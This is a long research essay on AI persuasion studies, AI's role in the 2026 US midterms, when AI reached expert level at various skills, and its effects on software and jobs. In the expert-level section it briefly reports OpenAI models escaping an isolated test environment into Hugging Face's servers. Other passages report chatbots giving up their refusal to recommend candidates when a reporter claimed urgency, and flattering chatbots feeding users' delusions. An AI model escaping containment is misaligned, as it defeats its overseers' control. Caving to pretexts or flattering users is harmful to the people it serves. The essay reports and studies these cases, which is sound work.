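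In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims. Their average effect rose by one point, which is within the margin of error.

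No individual human matched the AI either. The best persuader's estimated effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those experiments. Because each person had held only a few conversations, the team used a method that pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an unusually good persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

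The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position it defended, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The contest suited a machine in some ways. Debaters and canvassers usually speak, but here everyone typed. To keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not begin typing until the other person had replied. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do much better. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

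### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers slowed the AI down and limited the length of its replies to match the debaters'.

Speed was easy to control, but models don't reliably obey instructions about length. The team therefore reset the target every day to correct for earlier errors:

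new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the data already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 halfway through the experiment, the AI's target for the second half is (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words. By the end, the slowed AI had averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

The slowed AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants also said they had learned less from it and found its arguments weaker. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

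Persuasion also increased with claim density across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive in the 2026 data, which is evidence against a remark in Science News' 2025 article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that listing facts rarely changes minds unless a bot is doing the persuading.

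Participants were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when the claims were accurate as when they were false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Claim density is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. Between the slowed and the full-speed AI, the number of claims roughly tripled and the effect rose by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The coached debaters made only four or five claims in a conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI. At that rate, they should have trailed it by more than three points, yet they tied, and in shorter conversations. Either their claims were better chosen or they were doing something else that is not measured by counting claims.

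The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims directly. Slowing the AI changed its length, speed and claims at once. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because one is more likely to address what a particular listener cares about, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues had suggested that their quiz results arose because AI expresses more conviction than people. The 2026 conversations count against that explanation, because the AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" than the human persuaders did.

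### What volume implies about general ability

As with Deep Blue, a large part of the machine's lead came from speed. Language models could already write much faster than people in 2020. If they beat the experts because of speed, they took a shortcut, and the result should hardly change estimates of how near general AI is.

But speed can't explain the whole performance. Deep Blue would have played very badly if limited to Kasparov's three positions a second, whereas the slowed AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world. Small models are also fast, but they persuade much less. The open models that received identical training in 2025 ranged from one that can run on a phone to one trained with about 5,000 times as much computation. At 1.8 points for each tenfold increase, that is a difference of nearly seven points. The obvious candidates for explaining it, other than speed, are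 knowledge of the subject and the ability to make a relevant reply.

So the tie is better evidence of general ability than the win is, but it probably adds little to what other tests of the same models had already shown.

The source of AI's lead hardly matters for the causal reading, because a campaign that wants to change minds by text has no reason to slow its AI down. It would matter if persuasion moved to speech, where nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. AI might then lose much of its advantage over a good human speaker, but nobody has tested this yet.

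### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to take a political action, which requires more of a participant than changing an answer on a 100-point scale. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to give their name and e-mail address and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

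Participants who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave somewhat more money to the organisation. These are large effects, but the control group had talked about something unrelated, so some of the increase may come from simply hearing about the cause, which a leaflet might also have achieved.

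More surprisingly, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act also worked well, as did starting with a small request and building up to a larger one.

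A correlation of 0.05 across fifteen data points is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relation harder to detect. But the two effects also occurred in different people, with opinions moving mostly among those who had not supported the petition and signatures coming mostly from those who already did. Political scientists have long distinguished between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, and the AI appears to have done both by different means.

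If this is right, most experiments so far, including the contest with debaters, have measured something that poorly predicts what people will do. The result also weakens claim density as a general theory of AI persuasion, since more information did not lead to more signatures.

The last of the four experiments with experts addressed part of this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude explained concretely what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had done well with the petitions.

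Participants who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. Larger gifts among those who gave contributed more to this difference than the increase in the number of people giving.

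Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on empathy and on every technique the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning what to do next. These ratings may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The experiment also differed from ordinary canvassing. Participants could give away a pound they had received minutes earlier, which is easier to part with than their own money, and the canvassers typed instead of meeting potential donors in person.

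### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

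The AI's lead had therefore shrunk to 1.5 points, though still statistically reliable. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, only about a hundredth of one percent would be left after ten months, so the decay evidently slows. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The remaining effect also makes it less likely that participants were only being polite, since few would remember months later which answer was supposed to please the researchers.

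About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the team gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This may not matter for a charity, because it keeps the money from the first conversation. A political campaign would have to hold its conversations shortly before people vote, or repeat them.

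Nobody knows what repeated conversations would do. They might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or add to it each time, as the forecasts about AI companions assume. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence weakened over just ten questions, but Claude was misleading people about half the time. People might trust an assistant that was usually right for much longer. Testing that would take months of conversation with the same people rather than 14 minutes.

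## AI persuasion in elections, 2024 to November 2026

The researchers in these experiments paid people to listen, but a campaign has to compete with its rivals for voters' attention. Elections therefore test the causal reading in a way that experiments can't, and people have applied that reading most often to elections. By late November 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about how campaigns and voters had used AI, but very little about whether it had changed anyone's vote.

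### The warnings about 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Many commentators feared deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. According to Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free speech researcher, a vice-president of the European Commission compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), quotes another prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about AI-made fake content.

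Some of what people feared did happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting, and Donald Trump circulated an AI-made image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But researchers who looked for larger effects did not find them. Government Technology, a news site for public officials, reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in 19, with no clear sign that candidates had done much better or worse than the polls predicted. That count came before the American election of November 2024. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders likewise argued, in an analysis of that year's elections, that the feared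 "death of truth" had not arrived.

Comparing election results with polls is a fairly weak test. Polls are often wrong by a few points, and if fake videos had changed people's minds in August, the September polls would already have included the change. The comparison can rule out a large shift just before the vote, but not a small or gradual one.

### Simon and Altay's objection

Simon and Altay were sceptical before 2024, and they think the outcome supports them. They divide the fear about misinformation into three premises: AI will produce more of it, people will see it, and it will persuade them. They accept the first for the sake of argument. They call the second the main bottleneck, because a falsehood that nobody reads has no effect and voters already receive more messages than they can take in. Anyone who wants misinformation can already find plenty without AI.

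They doubt that more realistic fakes would help much either. A campaign can mislead people with an old photograph and a false caption. People also judge a video largely by who published it, so a poor phone clip shared by the BBC will have more influence than a flawless one from a stranger.

For the third premise, Simon and Altay rely on large field experiments that predate current AI systems. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no change in turnout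 or in opinions of the candidates.

Kalla and Broockman's estimate is the most relevant because it covers personal contact as well as advertising. In the 2026 experiments, AI moved opinions almost twice as much as professional canvassers did. If canvassers change hardly any votes in a real general election, an AI that was twice as effective would still change very few.

The objection is less convincing when voters start the conversation themselves. Simon and Altay accept that language models can change minds, for example by talking people out of conspiracy theories, but point out that reaching an audience with AI conversations currently costs more than reaching it by usual methods. In a survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news, and 27% trusted it for that purpose. These findings apply to a particular year, though, and Simon and Altay expect trust to grow if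 the models become more accurate.

### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns could use much better AI tools in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, had found only about $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put the new cycle's spending at $19.7 million or more by late May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put it at just under $80 million in early September. By the last weekend before the vote, spending had passed $187 million, for close to 300 advertisements.

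The project's staff and student coders look for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they miss advertisements that use it discreetly. A more thorough search may account for some of the increase since 2024, because the project described this as a new line of analysis in May 2026, but it could hardly explain a rise of more than 3,000-fold. The $187 million would still be only about 1.7% of the $10.8 billion in political ad spending that the tracking firm AdImpact forecast for the whole cycle in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026*.

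The use of AI in these advertisements varied widely. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), by the project's researchers, describes deepfakes, including one of a Republican candidate from Louisiana driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants, and barely visible changes, such as adding a crowd or improving the picture. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports an estimate by Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 with AI. Only 27% of the advertisements found by mid-October had a disclaimer about AI.

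Most of the AI-generated advertisements supported Republicans. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, says that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* instead says that more than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. KPBS's version better fits the project's October figures, which were 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending.

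The Democrats then won in a landslide. Two of their Senate candidates won despite being targeted by AI-made videos, one showing Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11" and the other showing James Talarico of Texas defacing a Bible with a crayon. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that the ads had not been pivotal, perhaps because many were absurd. A voter in Dallas remembered thinking they were obviously fake but could not remember what was in them.

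The KPBS headline goes further than this evidence allows. A Republican who lost by 53% to 47% with AI-made advertisements might have lost by 54% to 46% without them, in which case the advertisements moved one voter in a hundred. They might equally have reduced the candidate's vote. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar places or people who did and did not see the advertisements, preferably with exposure assigned at random.

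If losing shows that AI-made advertisements don't work, it also shows that ordinary ones don't. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that pro-Republican advertisers outspent their rivals in Senate races by $113 million in the second half of September and by about $70 million in the next two weeks.

Some advertisements may not have been meant to change anyone's vote. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested that AI-made advertisements are probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI*. A losing candidate's vote count would be a poor measure of how well their advertisements raised money.

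The advertisements also do not test the conversational skill that AI showed in the experiments. AI mostly supplied pictures, and people presumably still decided what to argue. Even proof that all 300 advertisements had failed would be weak evidence about what a persuasive chatbot can do.

### Conversations by text message

A few campaigns did use AI for conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how suppliers connect a language model to a campaign's speeches, press releases and website. The model then texts voters and answers those who reply. One supplier, Convos.ai, says its system discusses only the material it has received and scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer). The campaign can read the conversations and use the scores to decide whom to contact again.

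The Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages during the cycle, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per 1,000 messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about 17 per 1,000. Vector also says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, compared with the roughly six minutes typical of the 2024 experiment with American voters. These are the firm's own figures, and it has an interest in making the service sound effective.

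These figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. The people who reply to a campaign's text may be its strongest supporters, or opponents who want an argument. Vector trains its system in deep canvassing, which relies on patient listening. In the 2025 experiments, that approach worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Restricting a model to a campaign's own documents should make it less likely to invent things, but may also leave it with fewer of the checkable claims that made AI persuasive.

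People may also resist a machine when they know whom it works for. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an American and British experiment that found penalties for using AI, though participants only imagined being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with. A campaign's chatbot is biased by definition, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT, arguing for the consensus among economists, was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

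### What 35,000 conversations could achieve

A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. David Rand, one of the researchers who ran the experiments with voters in three countries, told AFP that about one in 25 American respondents had changed how they intended to vote. If all of Vector's 35,000 conversations had worked equally well, 1,400 people would have changed their intention. Rand also said that a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. If the conversations had taken place a month before the election, about 470 of those changes would have lasted until election day.

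Rand may have meant one in 25 of everyone in the experiment, or only of those who talked to an AI that opposed their candidate. If he meant the second group, the rate applies only to conversations with people the campaign still needed to win over. The table shows the effect of assuming that these were half of all conversations, along with some other changes.

| Assumption | Changed intentions |
|---|---|
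| 35,000 conversations, one switch in 25 | 1,400 |
| The same, but only half are with people the campaign needs to win over | 700 |
| The same half, and a third of the effect lasts | about 230 |
| All 35,000, at the rate of one in ten that Rand gave for Canada and Poland | 3,500 |
| Ten times as many conversations, one switch in 25 | 14,000 |

The higher rate isn't absurd for a midterm, because many voters know far less about a candidate for Congress than they did about Trump. But all these figures are based on counting a changed intention as a changed vote, which Rand warned against. They also depend on the assumptions that every switch favoured Vector's clients and that people who answer a text pay as much attention as paid participants.

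Vector's conversations were also spread over many contests. Suppose a Senate race is decided by 10,000 votes. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the loser would have needed 5,000 switches. If one conversation in 25 produced a switch, that would take 125,000 conversations and, at Vector's response rate, almost 11 million messages in one state. If one in ten did, it would still take more than 4 million messages.

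In a state legislative race decided by 100 votes, however, 50 switches would be enough to erase the margin. That would take 1,250 conversations and about 107,000 messages. Vector's technology could plausibly have decided a race that close, though there is no evidence that it did. At the same rate, Parsi's 400 conversations would have produced 16 switches.

The number of people persuaded is the number of conversations multiplied by the share that succeed, and the number of conversations could increase more. An AI that persuaded one person in ten instead of one in 25 would be two and a half times as effective. If one recipient in ten replied instead of about one in 86, there would be more than eight times as many conversations. The causal reading therefore depends more on getting people to talk to the AI than on making it better at arguing.

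No causal study of AI's effect on votes in the midterms seems to have appeared by late November. Researchers would struggle to detect an effect by texting a random half of a voter list. If each of Vector's messages went to a different person, texting would change about one voting intention per 2,100 people. Researchers would need about 18 million people in each half to have an 80% chance of finding such a small difference in a close race. They could detect an effect far more easily by waiting until people reply and then randomly giving half of them a conversation that makes no case for the candidate. The expected difference would be one in 25, and about 2,500 people in each group would be enough if they all answered a later survey. A firm with 35,000 conversations could easily run this test, although it might not publish a disappointing result.

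### Voters who asked a chatbot

Many more people consulted a chatbot on their own initiative. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one of them, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Campaigns have trouble getting voters to listen, but Johnson was already willing to because he had started the conversation himself.

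Estimates of how many people did this differ widely. In October, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. A September survey for a foundation of political consultants found that about one voter in five consulted chatbots about election news and voting. A third survey, by the National Conference on Citizenship with researchers from the Carter Center, found that 40% had used AI for at least one election task. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* reports that this figure had risen from 28%. The questions differed, and a broad one about using AI for any election task will produce a higher figure than one about chatbots.

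Most of these people apparently wanted facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an analysis of conversation records in which people asked factual questions, such as when the election was, far more often than they asked for judgements. A Yale University study of some 2,500 weekly chatbot users found more interest in advice, with 36% asking for help in choosing a Senate candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. But the researchers had recruited the participants to use a chatbot for election information, so the figure can't be applied to voters in general.

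Whether chatbots recommend a candidate depends heavily on how people ask. In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended one in 79% of conversations in which users had described their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy sent standard questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users just before the election. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

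This is probably because the Yale participants had whole conversations. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a similar experience. Five chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for, but four listed suitable candidates once the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. Tests that ask a single question will therefore miss much of the advice voters receive.

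The Princeton researchers also tested for subtler influence by asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated the political slant of the answers. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A week after the vote, the researchers repeated the test with 167 users for CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). The slant was then 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, but ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers.

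A slant of this kind would have little effect on the result of an election, because it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. It might make people surer of what they already think, but nobody has measured this, since both tests examined ChatGPT's answers and not what users did after reading them.

The danger would be greater if a company made its chatbot favour one side. Eight per cent of American adults is about 21 million people. If a chatbot tried to persuade all of them and one in 25 switched sides, more than 800,000 people would change how they intended to vote, or several hundred thousand if half of the users already supported the favoured side. There is no evidence that any company did this in 2026, but it is the only use of AI in the midterms that could have reached enough people to match the more alarming forecasts.

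Chatbots can also affect an election without persuading anyone. NPR reports that when a non-profit group tested seven of them, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. The group judged that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or vote on the wrong day. Claude did worst, giving wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting. Its developer, Anthropic, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because of how the group ran part of the test, but the group said a separate comparison gave similar results. Bode and Groome describe another study, which found that most such answers were accurate between 92% and 95% of the time.

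### Covert foreign campaigns

Foreign governments also used AI but struggled to find an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* gives several examples. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts from over 50 fake accounts and used more than 1,000 automated accounts to amplify them. It divided its efforts between the American, Israeli and French elections. An Iranian operation published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States.

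American intelligence agencies considered these efforts minimal overall, and the efforts did not increase around election day as officials had expected. This supports Simon and Altay's point that producing more material doesn't bring more readers. But the evidence covers only the operations that investigators caught, which are more likely to be the clumsy ones. The full extent of Russia's efforts in 2016 took years to become public, and Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might come to light only much later.

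### Whether early use understates later use

People who still expect AI to disrupt elections can reply that campaigns had barely started using it, and that the first television advertisements didn't show how much politicians would later depend on television. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the public and the press. By 2026 they were becoming less wary, partly because the Trump administration used AI images so freely. Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Facebook employee, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting with AI conversations.

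Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 AI-made advertisements will be indistinguishable from real ones and will target individuals by their online behaviour. These are poor reasons to expect larger effects. If Simon and Altay are right, a lack of realism never limited misinformation. Personal information added little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments. A large increase in the number of conversations would be a better reason, because conversations were the scarcest thing in 2026.

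The reply is reasonable, but people can make it after any election, including 2024's. It would be more useful if they said in advance what they expected. If campaigns held tens of millions of AI conversations with voters before the 2028 election and randomized trials found that these changed hardly any votes, low use would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Division and trust

Another reply is that the real harm doesn't show up in vote counts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2024, for example, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI-made, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own photographs (Atlantic Council, 2024).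 By then the public had heard months of warnings about deepfakes, which may have contributed to the disbelief.

Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Fakes might therefore do more harm by making people doubt accurate reports than by making them believe lies. Simon and Altay are not convinced that a flood of AI content would cause such doubt, because most people get their news from a few sources they trust.

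There is little direct evidence from 2026 on whether AI reduced trust in the vote. KPBS reports a survey in which 61% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. But people can worry about deepfakes without losing trust in the vote. To show that AI caused a loss of trust, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and compare those who saw many fakes with those who saw few.

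The evidence on division is even weaker. The video of El-Sayed with the 9/11 cards could have made some viewers more hostile to Muslims or immigrants even if it won no votes for his opponent, but nobody seems to have tested whether it did.

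## Whether persuasion came before other disruption, 2025 to 2026

By November 2026 nobody had shown that AI persuasion had swung an election, but persuasion could still be an early indicator of wider disruption without having done so. If it is, AI should have reached expert level at persuasion before it started to change other things. The dates don't fit this well, because AI reached expert level at persuasion, programming and breaking into computers within roughly a year, and programmers had been using AI at work long before that.

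### When AI reached expert level

A test shows only that a system had an ability by a certain date. Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments with expert persuaders in October 2025, and AI may have become more persuasive than the experts before then. The best model in the large British study had already moved opinion further than the elite debaters later did, but the issues and participants differed, so this is only a hint that AI was ahead by the spring of 2025.

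Programming is harder to date because it consists of many tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026, so Claude passed the researcher's result between those dates.

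AI took longer to match people at everyday coding. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', and by mid-2026 many thought it was about equal. Staff did not all agree, and they were judging their employer's product.

Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. The contestants are the world's best school pupils, so a standard based on professional mathematicians would give a later date.

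The evidence on computer intrusion comes from 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could fix them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models both found and used flaws in July 2026, combining several that nobody had known about to get out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. No one has compared these models with human intruders under equal conditions, so calling them "expert level" is a judgement.

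| Skill | When AI reached expert level | Effects outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Between October 2025 and May 2026, or possibly by spring 2025 | No established effect on an election by November 2026 |
| Programming | Between May 2025 and April 2026 on one well-defined task, and around mid-2026 for everyday code at Anthropic | Widely used by 2025, after the first popular tool appeared in 2022 |
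| Mathematics | July 2025 on olympiad problems, later for research | Few outside mathematics itself |
| Computer intrusion | By about mid-2026 | A real break-in in July 2026 |

In the programming row, the date for use comes before the date for expertise, the reverse of what one might expect. GitHub, the website where most programmers share code, launched its autocomplete tool Copilot in June 2022. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on over 30 million changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Coding agents, which write and edit code with much less supervision, spread even faster. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted them within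 months of their appearance.

These programmers used AI before it matched the best of them. A tool that is often wrong can still save time if its user can spot and delete bad suggestions. AI persuaders beat the experts but still had trouble finding an audience. Whether a system has reached expert level seems to be a poor predictor of when it will start to matter.

### How the order depends on the threshold

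AI persuasion seems to have arrived much earlier if the threshold is matching ordinary people rather than experts. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* reported in February 2023 that GPT-3's messages were as persuasive as ordinary people's, more than two and a half years before the first contest with experts.

But parity with ordinary people is a strange standard for comparing fields, because nearly everyone has practised persuasion since childhood and most people can't write a computer program. AI passed the average person at programming almost as soon as it could write something that ran, and Copilot had been available for eight months when the Stanford result appeared. So persuasion didn't clearly come first by this standard either.

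If experts are the standard, persuasion arrived at about the same time as the other abilities, and the dates overlap too much to put them in order. We would expect this if the same general progress raised most abilities at once, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest. In that case, persuasion gives no advance notice of the rest. If the standard is talking almost anyone into almost anything, persuasion comes last, because no system has shown that it can do this.

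If we go by effects, AI disrupted programming first, by several years, and persuasion is still behind, except for influence that nobody intended. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that most people were surprised by AI companions and "AI psychosis", cases in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. If persuasion is defined broadly enough to include flattery, AI was affecting people through products they already used, and this began before it beat any debaters.

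### Why more code did not mean as much more software

Programming is also the best field for seeing how much of an ability turns into impact, because software passes through stages that researchers can count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used Microsoft's internal records to identify when each began using an AI tool. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Comparing new users with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, because some of the latter were probably using AI privately.

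AI autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The like-for-like comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a big drop. The drop is even bigger starting from lines of code, which agents that work alongside a programmer raised by 741%, while raising releases by 20%.

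Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not at all easily. For a single stage of production, with equal weights that I have not taken from the paper but that keep the arithmetic simple, the relation would be:

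output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. More code can't raise output beyond that unless people also do more or AI takes over their part.

The team then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, most sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

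*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. According to the paper, these counts do not establish how much additional usable software resulted.

### The gap for young workers

Employment is the other place to look for disruption. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The study ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

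Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it is not a 19% fall in employment. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

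Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out. The evidence since then is against them, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The gap also remains when the team excludes technology firms. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than just to help.

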